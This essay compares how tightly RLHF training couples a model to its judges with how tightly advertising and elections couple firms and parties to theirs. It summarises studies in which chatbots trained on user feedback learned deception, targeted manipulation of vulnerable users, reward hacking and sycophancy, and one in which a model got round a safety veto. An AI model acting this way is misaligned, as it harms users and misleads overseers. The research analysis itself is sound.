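# Whether AI training ties optimizer and evaluator more tightly than markets or politics do

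## Optimizers, evaluators and what it means to couple them

Companies that train chatbots, firms that advertise and parties that campaign all adjust what they offer to the judgments of the people they offer it to. The offer can also change those people. For example, a woman who wants to eat better asks a chatbot for advice and gives its answer a thumbs-up. The same evening she sees an advert for a breakfast cereal, which she may or may not buy, and receives a leaflet about school meals from a city council candidate a month before the vote. The chatbot's developer, the cereal maker and the candidate all want her approval and will change their next answer, advert or leaflet according to whether similar people gave it. If this week's offers change her ideas about food, they will partly shape her later judgments, which will in turn guide what she is offered.

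An optimizer is a process that changes an offer so that it scores better, such as a training algorithm, a firm or a party. An evaluator is the person or system whose judgment determines the score, such as a paid rater, a user, a buyer or a voter. Preference manufacturing occurs when an optimizer changes what people want or approve of so that they judge its output more favourably. Economists have long used the term "endogenous preferences" for wants that come partly from the system supposed to serve them. The question is whether training a model on human ratings makes this feedback loop faster and stronger than advertising or campaigning does. Some think training is the tighter loop, others think it is looser than it looks, and others think commerce and politics shape people far more widely, however tight the training loop is.

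### How training on human ratings works

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large model at this stage that was given the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments of web-page trivia. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in several stages, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the stage at which people's judgments enter.

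Developers first train the model on example questions and answers until it reliably answers. Then a rater, usually paid, compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The chosen reply need not be correct, only better than the other. Comparisons are useful because most people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this step when training InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose method became the template.

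Nobody can have a rater sit beside the training run and score every reply it produces, so the developers fit a reward model: a second model that predicts the raters' choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. It gives every reply a hidden score and makes the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depend only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$:

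$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. The rater picks the higher-scoring reply about 73 per cent of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88 per cent of the time when it leads by two. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen reply one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected reply one point higher. In the second case, the fitting procedure pushes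 the two scores back towards the order the rater gave.

To train the assistant itself, the training program takes a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), has the assistant write replies, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. In the standard set-up, an episode (the unit that training scores) is one prompt and one reply, and the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

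Left alone, this procedure would chase the reward model's score wherever it led, including into nonsense. Developers therefore charge the model for drifting from its starting point. The objective, which *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still gives as the standard one, is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, and KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities over replies have moved. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, programmers take the charge out of the reward itself: a reply that the new model is twice as likely to produce as the old one loses $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. The number $\beta$ sets how much this hurts. Lambert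 derives the model that would do best under the objective, and its form is instructive:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So training reweights what the model was already inclined to write. If two replies were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher, that one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and some 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$.

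The drift penalty limits how far the model moves from the starting model, but no term in the objective measures how much the people it talks to have changed. The model's replies could change people's tastes without raising the penalty, as long as the starting model would readily have written the same replies.

RLHF is only part of how developers now train assistants, and in some other parts no person does the evaluating. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers increasingly train on the result of that check. They also use other AI models for much of the comparing, because a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent, by Lambert's estimate for 2026.

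### Purchases and votes in the same terms

Markets and elections have the same skeleton.

| Loop | Who judges | What signal goes back | What changes in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A paid rater | Which of two replies is better | The model's parameters |
| Training on user feedback | A user of the chatbot | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between two replies | The model's parameters |
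| Market | A buyer | A purchase at a given price, or none | Product, price, packaging, advertising |
| Election | A voter | One mark on a ballot | Programme, candidates, message |

A purchase shows the cereal maker that the woman bought a box, but not whether she liked the taste, trusted the health claim or gave in to a child. It shows nothing about the shopper who looked and walked on. Lambert, *Lecture 8*, part of a course that goes with the textbook, attributes this difficulty to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that what people choose is poor evidence of what they prefer. A purchase is still better than a rating in one respect, because the buyer pays for the cereal and has to eat it, while a paid rater judges an answer on behalf of strangers and never has to rely on it.

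A vote is an even coarser signal, because a single mark covers roads, taxes, school meals and the candidate's manner. The ballot is also secret, so no party can trace a mark to a person. Nor is there a neutral way to add the marks up. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can combine individual rankings while meeting a short list of fairness conditions. RLHF has the same problem, less visibly, when it combines many raters' choices into one set of scores.

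Firms and parties both test their choices before the final verdict. A firm runs A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to randomly chosen customers, and keeps the version that sells more. A party commissions polls and tries slogans on panels. Like a reward model, these tests are inexpensive substitutes for a judgment that is too slow or expensive to consult each time, and an optimizer that relies on them too heavily can do well in the polls but still lose the election. They differ from a reward model in how their results are used (see the last column of the table). Managers and campaign staff read the results, argue about them and sometimes ignore them, while a training algorithm uses scores to change parameters without any such discussion.

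### What makes a coupling tight

Coupling is how closely an optimizer and its evaluator are tied. It has four parts, and a loop can be high on one and low on another.

Speed is how often the optimizer updates on new judgments. A shop that changes its window display every Monday based on weekend sales is faster than a party that rewrites its programme after each general election. Repeated updates on the same judgments don't count. An RLHF run may update the model thousands of times against one reward model, but if people made the comparisons behind it last spring, none of those updates reflects a more recent human judgment.

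Resolution is how finely the judgments distinguish between outputs and between people. A restaurant card that scores each dish and records the table number has high resolution, while a ballot has very little. Training often discards resolution. Lambert reports that Anthropic's early raters marked preferences on an eight-point scale, and that the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before fitting the reward model.

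Influence is how much the optimizer's outputs change the evaluator. A jingle may have no effect, while a family doctor's advice may change what someone eats for life. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that influence also determines the optimizer's incentive to change people. A system that can barely affect them gains little by trying, while one that can change them easily will often score better if it does.

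Return is whether an evaluator judges again after the optimizer has influenced them. A café's regular customer comes back with tastes the café has shaped, while a traveller who buys from a station kiosk does not come back. Raters in AI training may be more like the traveller, since many leave after a batch of work and their choices are pooled with everyone else's.

A toy model shows why return matters so much. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a fixed rule scores every action, to cases where the scoring rule belongs to a person and can change. Each action by the system then alters both the state of the world and $\theta$, the person's state of mind, which determines how later actions are scored. In the paper's example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy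 theories or leave him alone. Bob initially hates the idea and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100.

Influencing Bob is a net loss over one step, breaks even over two and is a net gain over three. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore always convert him when the horizon is longer than two steps. The numbers are invented, and the example shows only that the incentive exists. Carroll and colleagues insist in the 2023 paper that a real system may not exploit such an incentive, because its data may be limited or its training weak.

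Bob's arithmetic applies only if Bob comes back. A standard RLHF episode ends after one reply, which a frozen reward model scores, so later approval within the episode can't make up for an early loss. A single reply can still do harm, because a confident falsehood can mislead a rater before they rate it. Carroll and colleagues also find that shortening the horizon can remove some incentives to influence people and create others.

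### Exploiting, informing and reshaping a judge

An optimizer can raise its score in three ways that writing on this subject often runs together.

An optimizer can exploit an evaluator without changing it. If raters tend to mistake length for quality, training will produce longer answers and higher scores even though the raters' judgment stays the same. The clearest cases involve a frozen reward model. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare words because a quirk in the reward model scores them highly, and he reproduces a 2022 experiment by Anthropic. Researchers there split their comparison data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained an assistant against the first while tracking its score on the second. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second, because the assistant had begun to exploit errors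 specific to the first.

Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, usually starts as exploitation too, because people already wanted to hear it. Whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the replies is an open question in data collection, since that person may have a stake in the answer.

An optimizer can also change what the judge believes. If the chatbot tells the woman that the cereal is one-third sugar, she will judge the advert differently, though what she wants hasn't changed. The mechanism is the same whether the chatbot informs her with a true claim or misleads her with a false one.

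Or it can change what she wants. After a year of cheerful answers about treats, she may stop minding sugar even though she still knows everything she knew about it. Only this last case can be preference manufacturing in the strict sense.

A rough test can distinguish a judge who has been exploited from one who has been misled or whose wants have changed. If she was only exploited, she will mark down a padded answer once someone points out the padding, because her standards are the same as before. If she was misled, she will return to her old verdict once her false beliefs are corrected. If she has the facts, sees the flaws and still approves of what she once rejected, what she wants has changed. The cases overlap, since a false claim she cannot check both exploits her ignorance and adds to it. Carroll and colleagues' model does not separate them. Its symbol $\theta$ covers beliefs, preferences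 and emotions alike, so a change in Bob's $\theta$ could be a change in any of the three.

Many such changes are welcome. A good cookery teacher changes what her pupils believe about salt and, in time, what they enjoy eating, and few pupils complain. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives a plainer example, a news service that updates its readers' beliefs, and rejects the idea that any large departure from a person's starting state is a harm. It proposes covertness as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, because someone who knows that another party is trying to change her mind can resist or consent. The definition of preference manufacturing provides another, since it requires the change to favour the optimizer's own output. Better taste often does the reverse, as when a pupil who has learned to cook becomes more critical of her teacher's food.

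The mathematics cannot determine which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues show that the numbers in Bob's example also fit a different story, in which the influence that looked sinister looks desirable. Always judging by a person's earlier preferences does not help much either. They imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences he held at the start, including unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits, even though Charlie would have come to question them on his own. The paper compares eight ways of deciding whether earlier preferences, later ones or some mixture should count. Each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that in many situations the system's best option is to do nothing.

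## The case that AI training is the tighter loop

People who think AI training is the tighter loop start with how each system responds to a judgment. A cereal maker that tests two boxes learns which sells better and prints that one. But someone had to design both boxes first, and the result doesn't change the recipe, the price or the television advert. A training algorithm adjusts the whole model's parameters after each batch of scored replies. Every later reply comes from those parameters, so a batch of conversations about breakfast can change how the model talks about exercise.

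### What a gradient does with a score

The usual family of methods, policy gradients, needs very little from the evaluator. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, sets out the simplest case: a model picks one of several outputs, and a black box returns a number for it with no reasons and no correct answer. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average reward fastest. For a prompt $x$, a reply $y$ and a model $\pi$, it is

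$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The average on the right runs over replies that the model itself writes, so the algorithm can estimate it from samples and scores alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that smokers ask a chatbot whether it is too late to quit. The model gives blunt advice to quit 70 per cent of the time, gentle encouragement to quit 25 per cent of the time and permission to keep smoking 5 per cent of the time. Users score these replies 0.4, 0.6 and 1, so the average is 0.48. If the model has one adjustable weight for each kind of reply, the formula pushes each weight by the reply's probability times the gap between its score and the average. That comes to −0.056 for bluntness, +0.030 for encouragement and +0.026 for permission. A firm that tested bluntness against encouragement would have kept encouragement.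 Training also strengthens the rare permissive reply, which nobody had proposed testing, and with enough steps and no drift penalty the model ends up giving it almost every time.

The weak point in this argument is that a score contains little information. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts reinforcement learning with the first stage of training, where the model gets a correction on every token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning, it often gets a single mark, success or failure, at the end of an output that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that if the model writes $k$ replies to a prompt and each is marked pass or fail, the marks provide at most $k$ bits of useful information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

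A test of two cereal boxes also yields at most one bit, as does a rater's choice between two replies, so by this measure the algorithm learns no more from a verdict than the cereal maker does. A hundred thousand of these choices hold at most 12.5 kilobytes, about a few pages of plain text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* similarly compares the terabit of weights in a large model with the gigabit or megabit of data that later training supplies. The fact that training adjusts every parameter therefore doesn't prove that it controls the model finely.

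Part of the argument still holds, for two reasons. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* also points out that the small amount of signal separates cleanly from the noise, because over many samples the features of a reply that matter to the score rise and fall with it, while irrelevant features do not. And training mostly reweights what a model could already write, which takes far less information than teaching it something new. Developers can also use process reward models, which score each step of an answer separately. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that this recovers some of the feedback lost in a single final score. This leaves a narrower claim than the original, that training can find variants nobody thought of and spread a lesson from one conversation to others, but each verdict steers it only roughly.

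### One channel for the product, the pitch and the verdict

When the woman from the earlier example buys cereal, the product is in the box, the advertising was on television, and she makes her choice at the till. When she talks to a chatbot, all of this happens in one window. The reply is the product, its wording also persuades her, and the thumbs-up button is underneath. Carroll and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that RLHF may for this reason push a model to get its replies chosen by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Raters often have to judge a reply's value from the reply itself.

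The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a workshop paper on how preferences form, cites the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment described by its survival rate over the same treatment described by its death rate. A pollster chooses the framing separately from the candidate, whereas in a chat the optimizer's own output frames how the user will judge it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) even studies how to influence raters so that the preferences they express fit the statistical model that training assumes.

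A market trader also sells, persuades and gets the customer's answer in one conversation, so combining these in a single channel is not unique to AI. But a customer who buys tomatoes finds out within days whether they were any good. Chatbot advice also gets tested in practice, though often after the user has rated it. The argument is strong where users rate answers on the spot and cannot check them, as with most health advice, and weak where the answer is code that either runs or doesn't.

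Long conversations add another problem, because if the tenth message persuades a user that the second was wise, her rating at the end rewards both. In Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, an AI would earn reward for turning him into a conspiracy theorist, even in a single step, if only his judgment after the change counted.

### Ten rounds with a user who can change

Bob's case is an instance of what the 2024 paper calls a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. Written out in full, it has a set $S$ of states of the world, a set $\Theta$ of states of mind that the person might be in, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ that gives the chances of the next state of both kinds, and a separate reward function for each state of mind:

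$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle, \qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Sometimes a single plan is best by every standard the person might come to hold. When no plan is, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which of those standards to use.

Suppose a system serves one user for ten rounds, and his standards change only if the system changes them. If it caters to his current standards, he scores each round at 5, for a total of 50. It can instead spend the first round changing his standards, which earns 0, and cater to the new ones for the remaining nine. Those nine rounds are worth 8 each by the new standards, for a total of 72, but 2 each by the old ones, for a total of 18. The original service would be worth 3 a round by the new standards, or 30 in total. Under the paper's eight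 objectives, the two plans compare as follows.

| Objective | What scores the rounds | Serve him as he is | Change him | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His standard at each moment | 50 | **72** | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | His standard at the end | 50 | **72** | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | His standard at the start | **50** | 18 | Can lock people into old views |
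| Natural shifts reward | The standard he would have had without the system | **50** | 18 | Cannot aim to improve on natural change |
| Constrained real-time reward | His standard at each moment, with plans that alter it ruled out | **50** | Ruled out | Also rules out teaching and therapy |
| Myopic reward | His current standard, one round at a time | **5** in round one | 0 in round one | Ignores costs that come later |
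| Privileged reward | One standard that the designer picks | 50 by the old, 30 by the new | 18 by the old, 72 by the new | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every standard must find the plan at least as good as inaction | Passes | Depends on what inaction means | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Real-time and final reward favour the change because they let the changed user score the results. After three rounds, the change is already ahead by 16 to 15. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two possible standards, a one-way switch between them and no randomness. If the average score after the switch is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward will favour the switch once the horizon is long enough.

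The objectives that leave this user alone fail in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. Scoring by his initial standard favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though each step scores −10 by the standard he holds once he is a poet. Myopic reward favours clickbait, which wins the next click but loses the site its readers' trust.

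ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") looks safest, but its verdict depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means carrying on with ordinary service, the change fails, because by the old standards it scores 18 and ordinary service scores 50. If inaction means having no system at all, which is worth 0 to everyone, the change passes, because its scores of 18 and 72 are both above 0. Ordinary service also passes, and neither plan beats the other by both standards, so the rule would accept either.

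Carroll and colleagues list RLHF as similar to both final reward and myopic reward, though these two give opposite answers in the ten-round example. Both descriptions can fit a single reply. The rater judges the reply after it has affected her, as with final reward, and training ignores anything she does later, as with myopic reward.

Kanwal and Tran respond to this work by proposing to govern how standards change instead of searching for the right one. They would ask whether a person's values stay coherent over time, rest on good information and still have the person's endorsement after reflection. They also split preferences into layers, from passing urges through goals and identity to lasting values, so that a system might change a craving without changing a value. They offer a framework but no experiment, and several of their examples of deliberate shaping, such as moral education and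 anti-smoking programmes, don't involve AI.

The same is true of the DR-MDP. Its definition doesn't mention neural networks, and a shop with regular customers fits it well. It can show that an optimizer can gain by changing people, but not that training gains more than commerce does. The case for the tighter loop also needs evidence that training finds strategies that change people in practice.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

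The most direct evidence comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta that had already gone through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They chose this feedback because developers get it continuously and for free, and because it fits developers' commercial interests.

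In each cycle, the current model held a batch of conversations, and a second language model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on those labels. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs of replies to the same prompt. The updated model held the next batch, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising. The conversations drew on about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

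| Setting | What earned a good rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling, theft or violence | Hardly any problem replies | Encouraged the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking-assistance | Not mentioning that the booking had failed, which the user could not see | Hardly any problem replies | Claimed success, cast doubt on the trip or carried on as if nothing had happened |
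| Action-advice | A risky act that the user was unsure about and would enjoy if he tried it | Some problem replies | Left out the drawbacks, so that many more users went ahead |
| Political-questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Already often agreed | Agreed with even the most extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice. Such replies appeared within a few cycles and grew more extreme. The training method had no special means of exploration and could only reinforce what the model happened to produce, so Williams and colleagues were surprised that it overcame the safety training at all. Crude labels on a small share of conversations were enough to produce this change quickly,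 which is a practical answer to the worry about bits.

Few people who talk to a therapist want approval for a theft, so the researchers reran therapy-talk with a mixed population. Some users, described in their background notes as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the vulnerable group, training produced a model that encouraged harm with them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of fading as the vulnerable share shrank. Selection may help to explain this, because only the top-rated 6.25 per cent of conversations became thumbs-up examples. If vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, their 2 per cent of conversations could make up almost a third of those examples.

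The word "gullible" might have made targeting too easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with users split evenly between the two groups. When the groups differed only in their favourite colour, the model learned to mislead those who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the original notes. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. This is coupling at high resolution, and it came from a single model shared by all users.

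The safeguards the researchers tried had mixed results. They first added standard safety data to every training cycle. Even when this data made up three-quarters of the total, harmful behaviour in therapy-talk barely fell, though the model scored better on public safety tests. They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the veto worked best in every setting. In booking-assistance, the veto stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to catch.

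Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not distinguish the trained models from the original, and they showed no difference at all when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. Asking the model to reason in writing before it answered did not reliably expose the problem either, because the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

### How far the experiment reaches

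No real person gave feedback in this study. Williams and colleagues call parts of the set-up unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful acts that reliably make users happier. They aimed to show that such behaviour can arise, and did not estimate how often it does. The Llama model they trained was less than a hundredth the size of today's leading models. The same behaviour appeared in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. That rules out a quirk of Llama but is little evidence about frontier models. Training on real users' reactions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and Meta with Love reactions, is a more realistic test of what happens in deployment.

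The experiment also supports only part of the theory. Conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not rise significantly further. So they did not observe a system giving up reward now to reshape a user for later, as in the ten-round example. They called the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering" because they thought the model exploited flaws in how users already judged and did not change users' standards. By the definitions used earlier, this is exploitation and, in the booking-assistance case, deception, but not preference manufacturing.

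Paid raters are harder to target than users because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models better at convincing human raters that wrong answers were right. The case for a tight loop is therefore strongest for training on user feedback and considerably weaker for the classic method, which uses a pool of paid raters.

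*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes close to a follow-up, though it does not replicate the study. El and Zou trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between them. In one version, they trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In another, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people had thought of each message, which gives much more information than a single mark.

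The trained models won more often, by about 3 to 5 percentage points on average, and harm increased in 9 of 10 pairings of a model with a type of harm. The rates of harm were mostly low, so some of the relative increases look large. Disinformation rose by 189 per cent in social media posts by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, but fell in those by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The richer feedback added 0.2 to 1.6 points in direct contests with the simpler method, so the shortage of bits may matter less than it seems.

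El and Zou also tested one result on people. Given pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. The gain is modest, but it shows that tricks learned from simulated buyers can work on human ones. The study also complicates the contrast between training and commerce, because the gradient-based training that tunes a chatbot can also tune an advert or a stump speech. A firm that trains its copywriting model on sales is optimizing much more closely than one that chooses between two boxes.

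### Tailored manipulation and broad advertising

In the 2 per cent experiment, one model served everybody and had to pick up cues about each user. Williams and colleagues expect the effects to get worse if developers fit a separate model to each person. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, June 2026) discusses that prospect. Gârbacea warns that a system that knows a user's values, biases and emotional weak points could pick the arguments and framings most likely to overcome that user's resistance. Traditional advertising and propaganda have to appeal broadly. Gârbacea also describes "preference laundering", in which long use gradually leads the user to want what the system aims for. That would be preference manufacturing in the full sense, unlike feedback gaming.

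The contrast fits a television advert better than an online one aimed at a narrow group. How much tailoring adds to persuasion has to be measured, and the paper offers no experiment of its own on this. It does describe a loop in which the product, the pitch and the verdict all pass through the same channel, and the optimizer also has information about the person at the other end.

Gârbacea nevertheless argues for personalized models, because a pooled reward model averages away real differences between raters. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful ones, the minority gets a model that suits it badly. Gârbacea also considers imposing the majority's taste on everyone a form of manipulation that makes people more alike. The paper proposes letting tone, length and level of detail vary freely between users, adding safeguards for sensitive subjects and vulnerable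 people, and keeping facts and safety the same for everyone.

Those bounds would clearly forbid the advice to the pharmacist. The booking assistant is a harder case. Once the veto blocked its lies, it asked users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Taken alone, the question contains no false statement and could pass for a considerate choice of emphasis.

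## The case that AI training is the looser loop

The case for a tight loop depends on a judge who encounters the model again, whose opinion counts in its training, and whom the model can change while training runs. Paid raters seem to fail all three conditions. Critics of the tight-loop view also object that much current training barely uses human judgment.

### Raters who come and go

When a student spends a summer comparing chatbot replies and then returns to university, someone else provides the next batch of labels, so any change the model made to her tastes doesn't affect those labels.

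A toy model, offered as an illustration and not an estimate, shows how much this matters. Each round of labelling shifts everyone who takes part by an amount $a$, always in the same direction. A share $r$ of them return for the next round (this $r$ is a share, not a reward), and newcomers with no shift replace the rest. If the pool brings an average shift of $D_n$ to round $n$, then

$$D_{n+1} = r\,(D_n + a), \qquad \text{which levels off at} \qquad D = \frac{r\,a}{1-r}$$

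Growth stops once the leavers take away as much shift as each round adds.

| Share who return | Shift the pool brings to a round, in the long run | Shift by the end of that round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $a$ |
| 0.5 | $a$ | $2a$ |
| 0.9 | $9a$ | $10a$ |

If everyone returns, the shift grows by $a$ every round and never levels off. At a return rate of 0.9, the pool's shift eventually levels off at $9a$, but after ten rounds it has reached only about $5.9a$. People also drift back to their old tastes. If returners keep only half of their shift between rounds, the pool's shift at the same return rate levels off at about $0.8a$.

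The first reply is in the right-hand column. Turnover among raters limits drift between rounds, but raters read an answer before they rate it, so a persuasive answer can raise its own rating even if the rater never returns. The size of this effect depends on the task. Comparing two finished dinner menus probably won't change what a rater likes to eat, but an hour spent planning a menu with the model, answering its questions and reading its remarks about health, gives it many more chances to do so.

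The second reply is that newcomers may already be shifted when they arrive. Someone who starts rating chatbots in 2026 may well have used them for years. If newcomers bring a shift of $b$ from their own use, the long-run level becomes $ra/(1-r) + b$, and no amount of turnover gets it below $b$.

The return rate is hard to estimate, partly because returning raters' share of the judgments matters more than their share of the headcount. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, reported that developers typically relied on fewer than 100 crowdworkers, and that a few of these could produce most of the data. Five contractors supplied half of one OpenAI dataset, and about 20 workers supplied 80 per cent of one from Anthropic. Suppose that 20 of 100 raters return and make 80 per cent of the next round's comparisons. The formula gives a long-run shift of about $4a$ if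 the return rate is measured by judgments, compared with a quarter of $a$ if it is measured by headcount.

Those datasets are several years old, and the public ones rarely allow anyone to repeat the calculation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that such data often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the rater, and usually do not record what she had seen before.

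### One voice in the pool

Even if a model permanently shifts one rater's preferences in its favor, her comparisons are only part of the reward model's training data, because most developers fit one reward model to all raters' comparisons, as *PerSPL* (2026) notes. If $N$ raters contribute equally and one rater's preferences shift, the average shifts by $1/N$ of that amount.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) make this idea more precise in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's taste is a weighted sum of features of a reply. If raters are also perfectly consistent, and each supplies the same share of labels on every kind of question, then training on their pooled labels works, on average, like picking one rater at random and following her preferences, where her chance of being picked equals her share of the labels.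 In a pool of 100 raters who label equally, each has a 1 per cent chance, but each of the five busy contractors in the OpenAI dataset would have had about 10 per cent.

The lottery describes a model that reproduces the raters' split, but training often exaggerates that split. Suppose 100 consistent raters divide evenly over two replies that the starting model was equally likely to write. If one rater changes sides, the split becomes 51 to 49 and the fitted scores move 0.04 apart. The formula for the best model under the drift penalty then gives the favoured reply a probability of 51 per cent with $\beta = 1$ but 60 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$. So with the lower $\beta$, one rater in a hundred can shift the model's behaviour by ten percentage points. One voter can have an even larger effect in an evenly divided election, by deciding the whole result.

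Pooling raters' choices also fails to find the average of what people want when they disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, standard reward modelling ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives, regardless of how strong the preference behind each win is.

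The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would mostly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes an answer one point worse for the 80 per cent of users who are well off and twenty points better for the other 20 per cent. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 3.2 points, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out. The reward model therefore scores answers that omit the grant about 1.4 points higher, and the chatbot stops mentioning it.

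A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how strongly, so a model gains nothing by strengthening a preference that is already in its favor. It gains most by influencing raters who were close to indifferent.

A single rater can also gain influence by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can reward people who misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two-labeller examples for two other ways of combining judgments. In each, one labeller overstates a dislike and gets a model she actually prefers to the one honest answers would have produced. So $1/N$ is a fair guess at one honest rater's weight in a large, even pool, but it is not an upper limit on the influence a rater can have.

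### Weaknesses that everyone shares

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions. If most raters are a little too fond of agreement, adding more raters makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

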